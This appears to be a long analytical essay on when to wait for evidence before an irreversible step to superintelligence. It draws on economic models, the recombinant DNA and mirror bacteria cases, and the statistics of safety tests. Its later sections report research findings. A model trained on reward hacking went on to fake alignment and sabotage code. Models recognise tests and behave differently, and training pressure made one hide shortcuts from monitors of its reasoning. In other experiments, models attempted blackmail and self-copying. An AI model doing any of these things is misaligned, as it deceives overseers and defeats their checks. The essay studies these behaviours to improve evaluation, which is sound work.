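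In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence arrives at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology, even if none has. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, their formula implies that the first sectors should adopt it after about 18 years and the last after about 40. Nobody uses the technology for the first 18 years, yet the probability that it is harmful falls from 20% to 9%. They defend the assumption about evidence by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology has spread everywhere. That is plausible for a technology in limited use, but much less so for one that nobody uses. If evidence came only from use, the probability of harm after those 18 years would still be 20%. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and suggest that future work examine trying the technology in a few sectors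 first.

Their most surprising result is that a more productive technology can call for slower adoption. If the technology adds 1.8 percentage points to annual growth instead of 0.6, the first sectors should switch sooner, after about 9 years, but the last should wait almost 60. Delaying by a year loses only that year's extra output. But a sector that cannot give up a harmful technology suffers damage forever, and they assume this damage grows with the technology's power. At their discount rate of 4%, permanent damage adds up to about 71 times its first-year amount if it grows at 2.6% a year, and to 500 times if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth therefore increases the damage from getting stuck far more than the loss from a short delay.

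### Learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption about where evidence comes from. In Gans's model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in time equals the share of the economy using it, so there is no evidence without use. Gans contrasts this with *lab learning*, in which the chance of finding out does not depend on whether anybody uses AI, and points out that Acemoglu and Lensman assume lab learning.

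Suppose a regulator decides how much AI to allow now and can allow more next period, but can never reduce it. In each period, full use brings a gain of 1 if AI is harmless and a net loss of 2 if it is harmful. Gans's model then gives these levels of use in the first period:

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning only from use | Lab would find half of all harms |
|---|---|---|---|
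| 30% | 100% | 58% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 46% | 0% |

A regulator who thinks the chance of harm is 30% would allow full use of AI if there were nothing to learn. If use brings evidence, they allow less, so that they can limit the damage after bad news. A regulator who puts the chance at 35% would allow none if there were nothing to learn. If use is the only source of evidence, they should allow almost half, despite an expected loss in the first period, because otherwise they will never find out whether their pessimism was justified. If a laboratory has a good chance of finding the harm without any use, both regulators should wait for its results.

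If the regulator could also withdraw AI after bad news, and use were still the only source of evidence, immediate full use would be best in both cases. Lab learning would then not change how much AI to allow in the first period, because the evidence would arrive anyway and the regulator could act on it.

Gans thinks laboratories are better at finding direct effects than at predicting how people will adapt. For example, a laboratory could show that students can cheat with AI, but not how schools would teach once every student had it. Laboratories might therefore never produce evidence about harms that depend on how people adapt, however long society waits.

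Gans mainly considers harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, after which a regulator can still respond. As with Pindyck's project of uncertain cost, the argument can justify early steps after which people can still stop, but not the irreversible transition itself.

### Evidence that somebody has to buy

Environmental economists had already run into this problem with wild land. Attanasi and Montesano's *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (2010) traces it to two 1984 papers, one by Miller and Lad and one by Freeman. Both showed that if people can learn what land is worth only by developing some of it, leaving all of it untouched is a mistake. In Freeman's version, any development reveals everything, so a planner who wants the information should develop the smallest possible piece.

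In Attanasi and Montesano's model, evidence may arrive by itself, and the planner can make it more likely to arrive by developing more land, just as drilling deeper is more likely to show whether there is oil. They call the gain from evidence that may arrive by itself the *waiting value*. The additional gain from being able to obtain evidence by developing land is the *testing value*.

Suppose a forest will turn out to be worth either 100 more than farmland or 150 less, with equal odds. There is a 25% chance that the planner will learn which before the final decision. Clearing land raises this chance in proportion to the area cleared, by up to 50 percentage points. Their formulas give the share of the forest that the planner should keep for now:

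| Cost of keeping the whole forest for one period | Evidence only arrives by itself | Clearing land also brings evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 55% |
| 20 | 0% | 35% |

If keeping the forest is cheap, the opportunity to test leads the planner to clear almost half of it. If keeping it is expensive, the same opportunity leads the planner to keep a third of the forest instead of clearing it all. So the opportunity to test does not always reduce caution, since it can give someone who was about to commit fully a reason to commit partly and look at the result.

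In *Technology Speed Limits* and *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, small trials can be useful for what they teach, but a company's pilot project beats waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the project costs. For a crossing, what a test reveals must be worth both the expense and any chance that the test itself causes the catastrophe.

### When scale and time both matter

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* combines both ways of learning in one model, in which people's knowledge depends on how far they have scaled up a technology and how much time has passed. More of either can add to their knowledge but never reduce it.

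Some evidence requires both time and going closer. Suppose a drug is harmful only at high doses, and only after ten years. Neither one year at a high dose nor ten years at a low dose would reveal the harm. Running both trials would not reveal it either, because nobody would have taken a high dose for ten years. A technology that has grown quickly without trouble may therefore be less well understood than it seems, and a long pause at a small scale may not help much.

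They also allow later evidence to change the meaning of earlier results. A laboratory might dismiss an odd response from a small system as a glitch, then see a larger system do the same thing deliberately. The test of the small system was informative, but nobody could interpret it until the laboratory had built the larger one.

In their model, going further is irreversible, so a developer who goes slowly can still stop if bad news arrives. They recommend that a regulator limit how far developers can scale up in each period and revise the limit as evidence comes in. Going slowly also gives people time to reduce the harm, but they treat this safety progress as a separate reason. Their model can include both, for example by letting a dangerous technology become safe at some rate while people wait.

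### Pausing once the real system exists

Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that some of the best safety work cannot begin until researchers have the system they are worried about. Before then, they can study weaker systems and develop general methods, but they do not know which algorithms and designs the real one will use. Once it exists, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it might fail, and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress then slows because researchers make the easiest improvements first.

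In the first scenario of Bostrom's testing model, about sixteen months of work on the real system cuts the risk almost in half. At the 5% a year he assumes for ordinary safety work, the same reduction would take more than twelve years. A year's pause is therefore worth much more just before launch than several years earlier. If the decision-maker can also choose how quickly to develop the system, Bostrom finds that it is sometimes best to finish the system sooner than planned and then pause before launch. This captures the rapid safety gains at the end without making people wait too long overall.

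Bostrom counts the windfall from access to the real system as safety progress, but that access also brings evidence, and the tests in his model begin only once the system exists. Both the progress and the evidence are reasons to delay a pause until the end of development.

The argument has weak points. Nobody has measured the windfall, and the world may be more dangerous by then. Bostrom himself notes that systems close to superintelligence could help people make biological weapons or set off a major war, which he treats as a reason to keep the pause short.

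The most serious difficulty with a late pause is that researchers must be able to study the system without launching it. If the system could escape from the laboratory or manipulate the people testing it, building it might already be the irreversible step. People would then have to wait before building it, with poorer evidence. So anyone who relies on a late pause needs good reason to believe that the system can be contained while researchers study it.

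### Recombinant DNA: what people learned, and how

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study in reducing risk, the natural next step was to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Berg postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

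Time alone could provide some evidence about SV40. Fredrickson explains that some lots of polio vaccine had accidentally contained the virus, and that a survey in 1961–62 found antibodies to it in many people who had received the vaccine. Doctors could watch for cancers in these people whatever Berg did. But nobody had been exposed to gut bacteria carrying the genes of a tumour virus, so waiting would not show whether such bacteria were dangerous.

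In 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to suspend the experiments that worried them most. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The halt lasted a little over half a year. In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on terms for resuming the research. They wanted to start with strict precautions and revise them as they learned more, and they left some experiments off limits for the time being. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

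Three pieces of evidence then helped to change scientists' minds about K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most of them used:

| When | What researchers did | What they found | Did it require recombinant DNA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Had volunteers swallow K-12 | It usually survived in the gut for only a few days | No |
| 1977 | Reviewed earlier attempts to make K-12 cause disease | The attempts had failed, and an epidemic seemed very unlikely | No |
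| 1978–79 | Put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and exposed mice to it | It was far less infectious than the virus itself | Yes |

The volunteers and the review provided reassurance without any of the experiments that the moratorium had stopped. The mouse experiment tested the original worry much more directly, but it was the kind of work that Berg and his colleagues had asked people to suspend, and researchers did it in a maximum-containment laboratory. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its guidelines from January 1979, less than five years after the call for a moratorium, and relaxed them further later.

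Fredrickson opens with a recollection by the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could have determined the reality without experimenting and taking at least some risk. The mouse experiment would not have happened if the moratorium had continued. Most of the useful evidence came after the moratorium, from research done under precautions.

The halt did give people time to agree on those precautions. Roy Curtiss's laboratory in Alabama also completed a weakened strain of K-12 in 1976 that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. This was safety progress because it made the experiments less dangerous whether or not the original fears were correct.

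Recombinant DNA was a favourable case because scientists could take the risk a little at a time, in small experiments. A mistake in a sealed laboratory might have made a few people ill, but it probably would not have caused a worldwide catastrophe. Even with experiments this small, people found it hard to agree on how much risk to take to get evidence. Fredrickson describes five years of recriminations after Asilomar, including attempts in Congress and the courts to restrict the work.

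### Mirror bacteria: what people can learn without making one

Many molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, but life mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. In December 2024, a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* that nobody should make one. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also fail to stop it.

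Mirror life does not exist yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to develop it in 10 to 30 years. Scientists discussed the warning about mirror life at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. By mid-2026, some of them were pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) describes wide agreement that nobody should make the organism, but says it is harder to decide how much research on mirror molecules to allow.

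Researchers can learn a lot without making the organism. Chemists can already produce some mirror proteins and see how immune systems respond to them. In an experiment published in 1993, mice made antibodies against a small bacterial protein but not against its mirror image.

Symmetry makes other tests possible. An ordinary bacterium grows on mirror-image food just as a mirror bacterium would grow on ordinary food, so researchers can feed mirror-image nutrients to ordinary bacteria to find out which natural nutrients a mirror bacterium could live on. Similarly, a mirror-image copy of an antibacterial enzyme should attack ordinary bacteria as effectively as the natural enzyme would attack mirror bacteria. Either test could show that a mirror bacterium would struggle, and neither requires creating one.

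But each of these tests covers only one food or one defence. In a real infection, a growing organism would meet many defences at once. Observing this directly would require putting a living mirror bacterium in a living host, and a single escape might be impossible to reverse.

Some research both provides evidence and brings a mirror bacterium closer. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome would let chemists make many more mirror proteins for safety tests and new medicines, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. Banning mirror ribosomes would cut off some useful evidence, while allowing them would leave less work for anyone who wanted to make the organism. That is a reason to start with the tests that do not need a mirror ribosome.

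More evidence might not change the decision against making a mirror bacterium. Chemists can make many useful mirror molecules without a living organism, so people would lose little by never creating one. A lasting ban on the organism could therefore be right even if nobody ever learns exactly how dangerous it would be.

Research can still make an accident or an attack less harmful. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life. A detector would be safety progress because it might help people contain an escape, but it would not show whether a mirror bacterium could spread around the world.

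### Pauses that stop the evidence

A pause that cuts off the source of evidence has no quasi-option value. It can still be worthwhile if engineers use the time to make the crossing safer. In the crossing example, they would have to cut the risk in the hard case from 80% to below about 75%. Supporters of such a pause have to show that safety work can continue without the lost evidence, which may be difficult because engineers often need to see a system fail before they can fix it.

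In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to develop shared safety protocols. During the pause, the laboratories could have kept studying existing systems but would have learned nothing from more powerful ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that in hindsight the call looks premature, because people have learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which have not caused significant harm. The lack of harm is weak support for this view, since a reckless decision can also turn out well. What people learned is better support, because another six months with GPT-4 could not have shown how its successors would behave.

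The same reasoning will not always favour building the next system. Each system may provide better evidence than the last, but building it also leaves fewer steps before the crossing. An exemption for safety research has the same problem as permission to build a mirror ribosome. If the exemption covers only weak systems, researchers may miss the most important dangers, but if it covers the most powerful ones, the research itself could cause the crossing.

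## How much evidence before the crossing says about safety after it

In most versions of the crossing example, a decision-maker who waits learns for certain whether safety is easy or hard. Real tests are less reliable. A dangerous system may pass, a safe one may fail, and engineers may have to test a weaker system than the one people eventually launch. Such evidence can still be worth waiting for, but some mistakes reduce its value much more than others.

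### The strength of a result

Statisticians measure the strength of a test result by its *likelihood ratio*. For a crossing, this is the probability of getting the result if safety is hard, divided by the probability of getting it if safety is easy. To update a belief, multiply the odds by this ratio:

odds that safety is hard = earlier odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose 90% of dangerous systems fail a test, but only 10% of safe ones do. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it raises the probability that the system is dangerous from 50% to 90%. A pass has a ratio of one ninth and lowers that probability from 50% to 10%. If safe and dangerous systems fail equally often, the ratio is 1 and the result doesn't change the probability, however demanding the test looks.

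Some existing safety tests may do little to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that scores on many widely used safety benchmarks rise and fall with a model's general ability. A better score may then show only that the model is more capable, and a dangerous model could be just as capable.

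How strong a result must be to change the decision depends on the stakes. In the crossing example, crossing beats the fallback by 55 if safety is easy (95 against 40) and loses by 20 if safety is hard (20 against 40). The decision-maker should therefore take the fallback only if the odds that safety is hard are above 55/20, or 2.75 to 1, which is the 73% from earlier. If they start at even odds, they need a bad result with a likelihood ratio above 2.75 to choose the fallback.

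Some tests are better than others whatever the stakes. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved that one test is more informative than another, in the sense used for the irreversibility effect, exactly when the weaker test can be imitated by adding noise to the stronger one without knowing the truth. For example, reversing one result in eight at random turns a test that is right 90% of the time into one that is right 80% of the time.

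*Blackwell's ordering* cannot rank the 90% test against a second test that every safe system passes and half of dangerous systems fail. In the crossing example, waiting for the 90% test is worth 61.2 and waiting for the second test is worth 60. But if the fallback were worth only 25, the decision-maker would have to be more than 93% sure that safety was hard before taking it. A fail on the 90% test could not make them that sure, so that test would add nothing. A fail on the second test would still change their decision, because only dangerous systems can fail it.

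### Why a little information can be worth nothing

Take a test that is right with probability *a*, whether safety is easy or hard. A bad result has a likelihood ratio of *a*/(1 − *a*), so it can change the decision only if *a* is above about 73%. Above that level, waiting is worth

0.96 × (30 + 37.5*a*).

This stays below the 57.5 for crossing now until *a* reaches about 80%. Raising the test's accuracy from 50% to 73% adds nothing, and raising it from 73% to 79% adds too little to offset the 4% hazard.

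Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave a general reason why the first small amount of information is worth almost nothing in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984). Slightly informative evidence changes a person's choice slightly or not at all. If that choice was already the best one given what they knew, a slight change gains almost nothing. The value of information then grows faster as more arrives, so a laboratory that spends half of an adequate testing budget may get much less than half the benefit.

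The result has limits. *Expanding Multi-Market Monopoly and Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2021) points out that Radner and Stiglitz considered only evidence with a finite number of possible results. It also quotes two later economists, Chade and Schlee, who thought there ought to be many problems in which information has diminishing returns from the start. Even in the crossing example, a decision-maker who is 73% sure that safety is hard is indifferent between crossing and the fallback, so the slightest evidence either way is useful.

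Weak tests can also be useful in combination. Suppose each of several tests is right 65% of the time, and their errors are independent. One result alone could never change the decision. Two bad results together have a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, which is enough to change it, but two tests are still not worth waiting for. Five tests are worth waiting for if the laboratory can finish them all within the one period.

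### False passes and false alarms

Few real tests are equally reliable in both cases. Let *f* be the *false-pass rate*, the share of dangerous systems that pass, and let *e* be the *false-alarm rate*, the share of safe systems that fail. If the decision-maker crosses after a pass and takes the fallback after a fail, waiting is worth

0.96 × (67.5 − 27.5*e* − 10*f*).

Here 67.5 is the average value with perfect information. A false alarm lowers the value by 55 and a false pass lowers it by 20, and the formula halves both because safety is equally likely to be easy or hard.

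| Test | Dangerous systems that pass | Safe systems that fail | Worth of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 64.8 |
| Right 90% of the time | 10% | 10% | 61.2 |
| Right 75% of the time | 25% | 25% | 55.8 |
| Never fails a safe system | 75% | 0% | 57.6 |
| Never passes a dangerous system | 0% | 25% | 58.2 |

A test that safe systems always pass is worth waiting for as long as *f* is below about 76%. It can miss three dangerous systems in four and still be better than a test that is right 75% of the time. A fail proves that a system is dangerous, so even a small chance of a fail has some value. The Radner–Stiglitz result does not apply here because it assumes that weak evidence moves beliefs only slightly.

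A false alarm loses more value than a false pass in this example because the fallback is poor. If the fallback were worth 60, a false pass would lose more, at 40 compared with 35 for a false alarm. So people who disagree about how bad life without superintelligence would be should also disagree about which mistakes a safety test must avoid.

A test's value comes from the dangerous systems that fail it, so it can be well worth waiting for even if much of the danger remains after a pass. At a false-pass rate of 75%, a pass lowers the probability that safety is hard from 50% to only 43%, and the transition risk from 42.5% to about 37%.

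### When repeating a test stops helping

Repeating a weak test works well if its errors are independent, as Bostrom assumes. If every safe system and half of dangerous systems pass each test, ten independent tests would let through about one in a thousand dangerous systems.

Now suppose the mistakes share a cause. Of every 100 dangerous systems, 40 have a flaw that this test can never reveal, so they always pass. The other 60 pass one time in six. Half of dangerous systems still pass the first time, but repeating the test can catch only the other 60.

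| Passes in a row | Transition risk if mistakes are unrelated | Transition risk if 40% always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 20% | 27% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% |
| 10 | 5% | 26% |

Passing ten tests that all miss the same flaw is less reassuring than passing two unrelated tests. After the second or third pass, the laboratory would do better to look for a different test that can detect that flaw.

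Not knowing how good a test is has a similar effect. Suppose *f* is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, which also averages 50%. A dangerous system then has about a 17% chance of passing ten times in a row, compared with one in a thousand if *f* is known to be 50%, because the worse test would miss it all ten times about 35% of the time. The laboratory can fix this only by finding out how good the test is.

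### A first try that nobody can repeat

For superintelligence, some people think the most serious blind spot comes from testing the wrong system. Yudkowsky and Soares made this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that engineers have to make an AI safe before it is able to kill everyone, using methods that keep working once it is able to. If the methods fail at that point, nobody will be left to correct them.

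The online supplement *A Closer Look at Before and After* illustrates the problem using the example of Bob, a co-worker who might become dictator of a country. Someone could first make Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still refuse him the job, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army.

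Researchers could test a weak AI by tricking it into believing it had a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only an AI that is easy to fool, and only with a fake weapon. A system that had built its own escape route and understood it in detail would be in a different situation.

They also compare AI to physics. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries, but it would fail for cargo sent to another star at close to the speed of light. One of the few hints of trouble before Einstein was a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict almost the same thing at everyday speeds, so the likelihood ratio between them stays close to 1 even after thousands of successful everyday predictions. A weak AI's good behaviour may be similar evidence, if safe and dangerous AIs would both behave well while weak.

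*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of Mars Observer, a spacecraft that probably exploded because fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and collected in its pipes during an 11-month flight. Engineers could test parts of it in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but that did not prevent the failure. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, but they think this takes a well-tested theory of how the machine works, which AI researchers do not have.

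Part of the difficulty is that nobody has seen a system pass its safety tests and then cause a global catastrophe. So we can't measure the false-pass rate for superintelligence the way doctors measure how often a cancer test misses tumours, by following the patients who got a clear result.

The argument can be added to the formula for waiting. Let *g* be the chance, if the later system is dangerous, that the weaker system available for testing is harmless all the same. A harmless system passes, so the overall false-pass rate is

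*g* + (1 − *g*)*f*.

If *g* is 40% and *f* is 20%, the overall rate is 52%, which is below 76%, so the test is still worth waiting for. A pass leaves a transition risk of about 31%, and a perfect test of the weaker system would lower that only to 26%. To get below 26%, the laboratory needs to know more about how systems change as they become more powerful, because better tests of weak systems cannot reduce *g*.

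How valuable a piece of evidence is depends on what the decision-maker already believes. Someone who starts out 95% sure that safety is hard will cross after a passed test only if fewer than about 14% of dangerous systems would pass it. With *g* at 40%, no test of the weaker system could persuade them to cross. Weak evidence alone does not support Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that researchers should stop pushing AI further, because a decision-maker at even odds who thought the tests worthless would cross today. The conclusion also requires either the belief that safety is very probably hard or a fallback worth much more than 40.

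### Replies to the first-try argument

Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book objects that the danger depends on questions they leave open, including what happens before anyone builds a superhuman AI. If capabilities grow in small steps, each new system will resemble the last, and people can learn from many smaller tries.

Suppose there are ten steps, each with a 5% chance that safety methods which used to work stop working. If such failures stay hidden, there is a 40% chance that the methods will have failed by the end. If engineers detect and repair every earlier failure while systems are still too weak to do lasting harm, only the 5% risk from the last step remains. That risk does not go away, because some system will be the first to have a real chance of taking over. Small steps therefore help very little unless failures are visible.

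A second reply is that researchers can study failures in weaker systems. Researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, including Hubinger (2025), taught a model about *reward hacking* (getting a good score without doing the task properly) and then trained it on real coding tasks where it could cheat in this way. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious people and attempt sabotage, including sabotage of the code for the researchers' paper.

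This was valuable evidence, and nobody had to risk a catastrophe to get it. It also supports the worry about false passes. After safety training with ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a laboratory that ran only the chat tests would have passed it.

Deliberately flawed models can also provide some of the missing information about false-pass rates, since researchers know these models should fail. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that leaves a marker in its answers when it takes a prompt for a test, and whose training discourages it from mentioning that belief in its reasoning. Researchers can check their detection methods against the marker. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that developed by itself, so a method that detects the first could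 still miss the second.

The third reply is that researchers can read and change the numbers inside an AI model while it works, which they cannot do with Bob. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers using these numbers could tell test prompts from real ones to some degree in all six models studied. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

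Inspection of this kind could greatly lower the false-pass rate for the inspected model. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that applying the findings to a later system requires a theory of how AI minds change as they grow more capable, and that nobody can safely test this theory in the conditions that matter. Inspection therefore helps more with *f* than with *g*.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. This is a fair objection to near-certainty of doom, but it does not support near-certainty of safety. If the available evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, it gives neither side much reason to change its prior beliefs.

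### What researchers know about false passes

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* agrees that this behavior makes test results less trustworthy.

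In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise tests. They showed each model a mixture of conversations from tests and from real use, and asked which were tests. The models' scores were equivalent to picking out the test from a pair, one of each kind, between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. More capable models have come out since.

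Those scores are not false-pass rates, because the models were answering a direct question. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, or may recognise the test and behave no differently. Evidence on whether recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one study in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which similar changes had at most small effects on models' answers.

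Still, evaluators already face this problem. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. In effect, the evaluator judged that good behaviour would have had a likelihood ratio too close to 1 to be worth reporting.

Google found another way in which false passes can increase. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning. Many laboratories read this reasoning to look for signs of misbehaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results:

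| During the training run | Change |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | fell 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in its solutions | rose 26% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving while it was getting worse. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number its reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

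The false-pass rates for a single shortcut are 11.2% and 36.4% when someone checks for shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning. A model that takes many shortcuts would still be caught eventually, so the higher rate matters more if the danger lies in one decisive act. This was a small run and not part of any Google product, but it shows that developers can raise a test's false-pass rate by training a model against the signs they rely on to catch shortcuts.

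They may also not know how high it is. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet.

### What they know about false alarms

Researchers have paid less attention to false alarms, although these are the worse mistake in the crossing example. The Singapore Consensus lists behaviour that AI systems have shown in controlled experiments, including blackmail and attempts to copy themselves elsewhere. It describes this behaviour as a possible early warning, but notes that it occurred under specific circumstances. If a safe system would do the same in those circumstances, the behaviour is weak evidence of danger.

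A model's ability to recognise a test can also cause false alarms. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it can tell that nothing it does in a simulation will have consequences. A failed test would then overstate the danger, just as a passed test can understate it when a model behaves well for the evaluators.

Even a modest rate of false alarms can make an otherwise useful test not worth the wait. In the crossing example, a test that misses half of dangerous systems reaches that point once it also fails more than about 9% of safe ones. Nobody knows whether the best current tests meet that standard, because measuring their false alarm rate would require a set of models already known to be safe. For now, an alarming result is a better reason to investigate than to give up on crossing.

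### What they know about the change between systems

The *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence from before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to escape human control. Every test of those systems therefore took place before the change that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Researchers can observe only smaller changes, from one generation of models to the next.

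Some of these changes make tests less reliable. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the newest model they compared from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google was better at recognising tests than the same company's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that this ability appears to grow with model size. A false-pass rate measured on this year's model may therefore underestimate the rate for next year's.

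Small changes in training can also have unexpectedly broad effects. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* cites models that began to misbehave in many areas after further training in a narrow one. If that can happen to a model whose abilities hardly changed, it is risky to assume that good behaviour will survive a much larger change. But the same review finds mixed evidence overall, with some support for certain properties that could lead to a loss of control and less for others.

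None of this gives a value for *g*. Researchers could estimate it roughly by checking how well safety tests of past models predicted the behaviour of their successors. If the predictions were often wrong, *g* would probably be high for superintelligence too. If they were usually right, that would be some evidence for a lower *g*, but a slight improvement in coding ability is a much smaller change than gaining the ability to overpower everyone.

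A failure in a weaker system can also be a false alarm, because engineers may repair the flaw that caused it before they build the stronger one. The bad result is then out of date by the time anyone has to decide. A laboratory should therefore test again after each repair, preferably with a test that the engineers did not use while working on the repair.

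## How fast estimates of the risk have changed

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence is likely to change the decision-maker's estimate of the risk before the background hazard does too much harm. Researchers have recorded how far some estimates moved in the past and how far forecasters expect their own estimates to move by 2030. These records give a rough idea of how long a useful wait would be.

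### How to measure the movement

Any estimate today should equal the average of what it might be tomorrow, as with the laboratory whose risk was either 1% or 39%. An estimate may still change a lot, as long as the person making it cannot predict the direction.

Very low estimates cannot be expected to move much. If someone puts the risk at 0.1% but sees a 20% chance of later putting it above 1%, those cases alone would bring the average of their expected later estimates above 0.2%, when it should equal their current 0.1%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that a forecaster at 0.1% can consistently expect at most a 10% chance of later going above 1%.

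A simple measure of learning is the average squared change in a probability *p*. It is zero for someone who learns nothing. Someone who learns the whole truth moves to 1 with probability *p* and to 0 otherwise, so the average is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The share of the uncertainty that the evidence resolves is the expected squared change divided by this maximum. Starting from 50%, a typical move of 5 points resolves 1% of the uncertainty, and a move of 10 points resolves 4%. Squared changes add up over time because one year's change does not predict the next, so an estimate that typically moves 5 points in a year will typically move 10 points in four years, not 20.

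### Two attempts to change people's minds

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money for persuading others. According to Hadshar, at the end the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views.

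Rosenberg and colleagues tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and held one-to-one video calls. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

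Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, one from 60% to 30%, and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. That change was evidence of how carefully people would handle AI, but not much evidence of how hard it is to make AI safe.

The participants also looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

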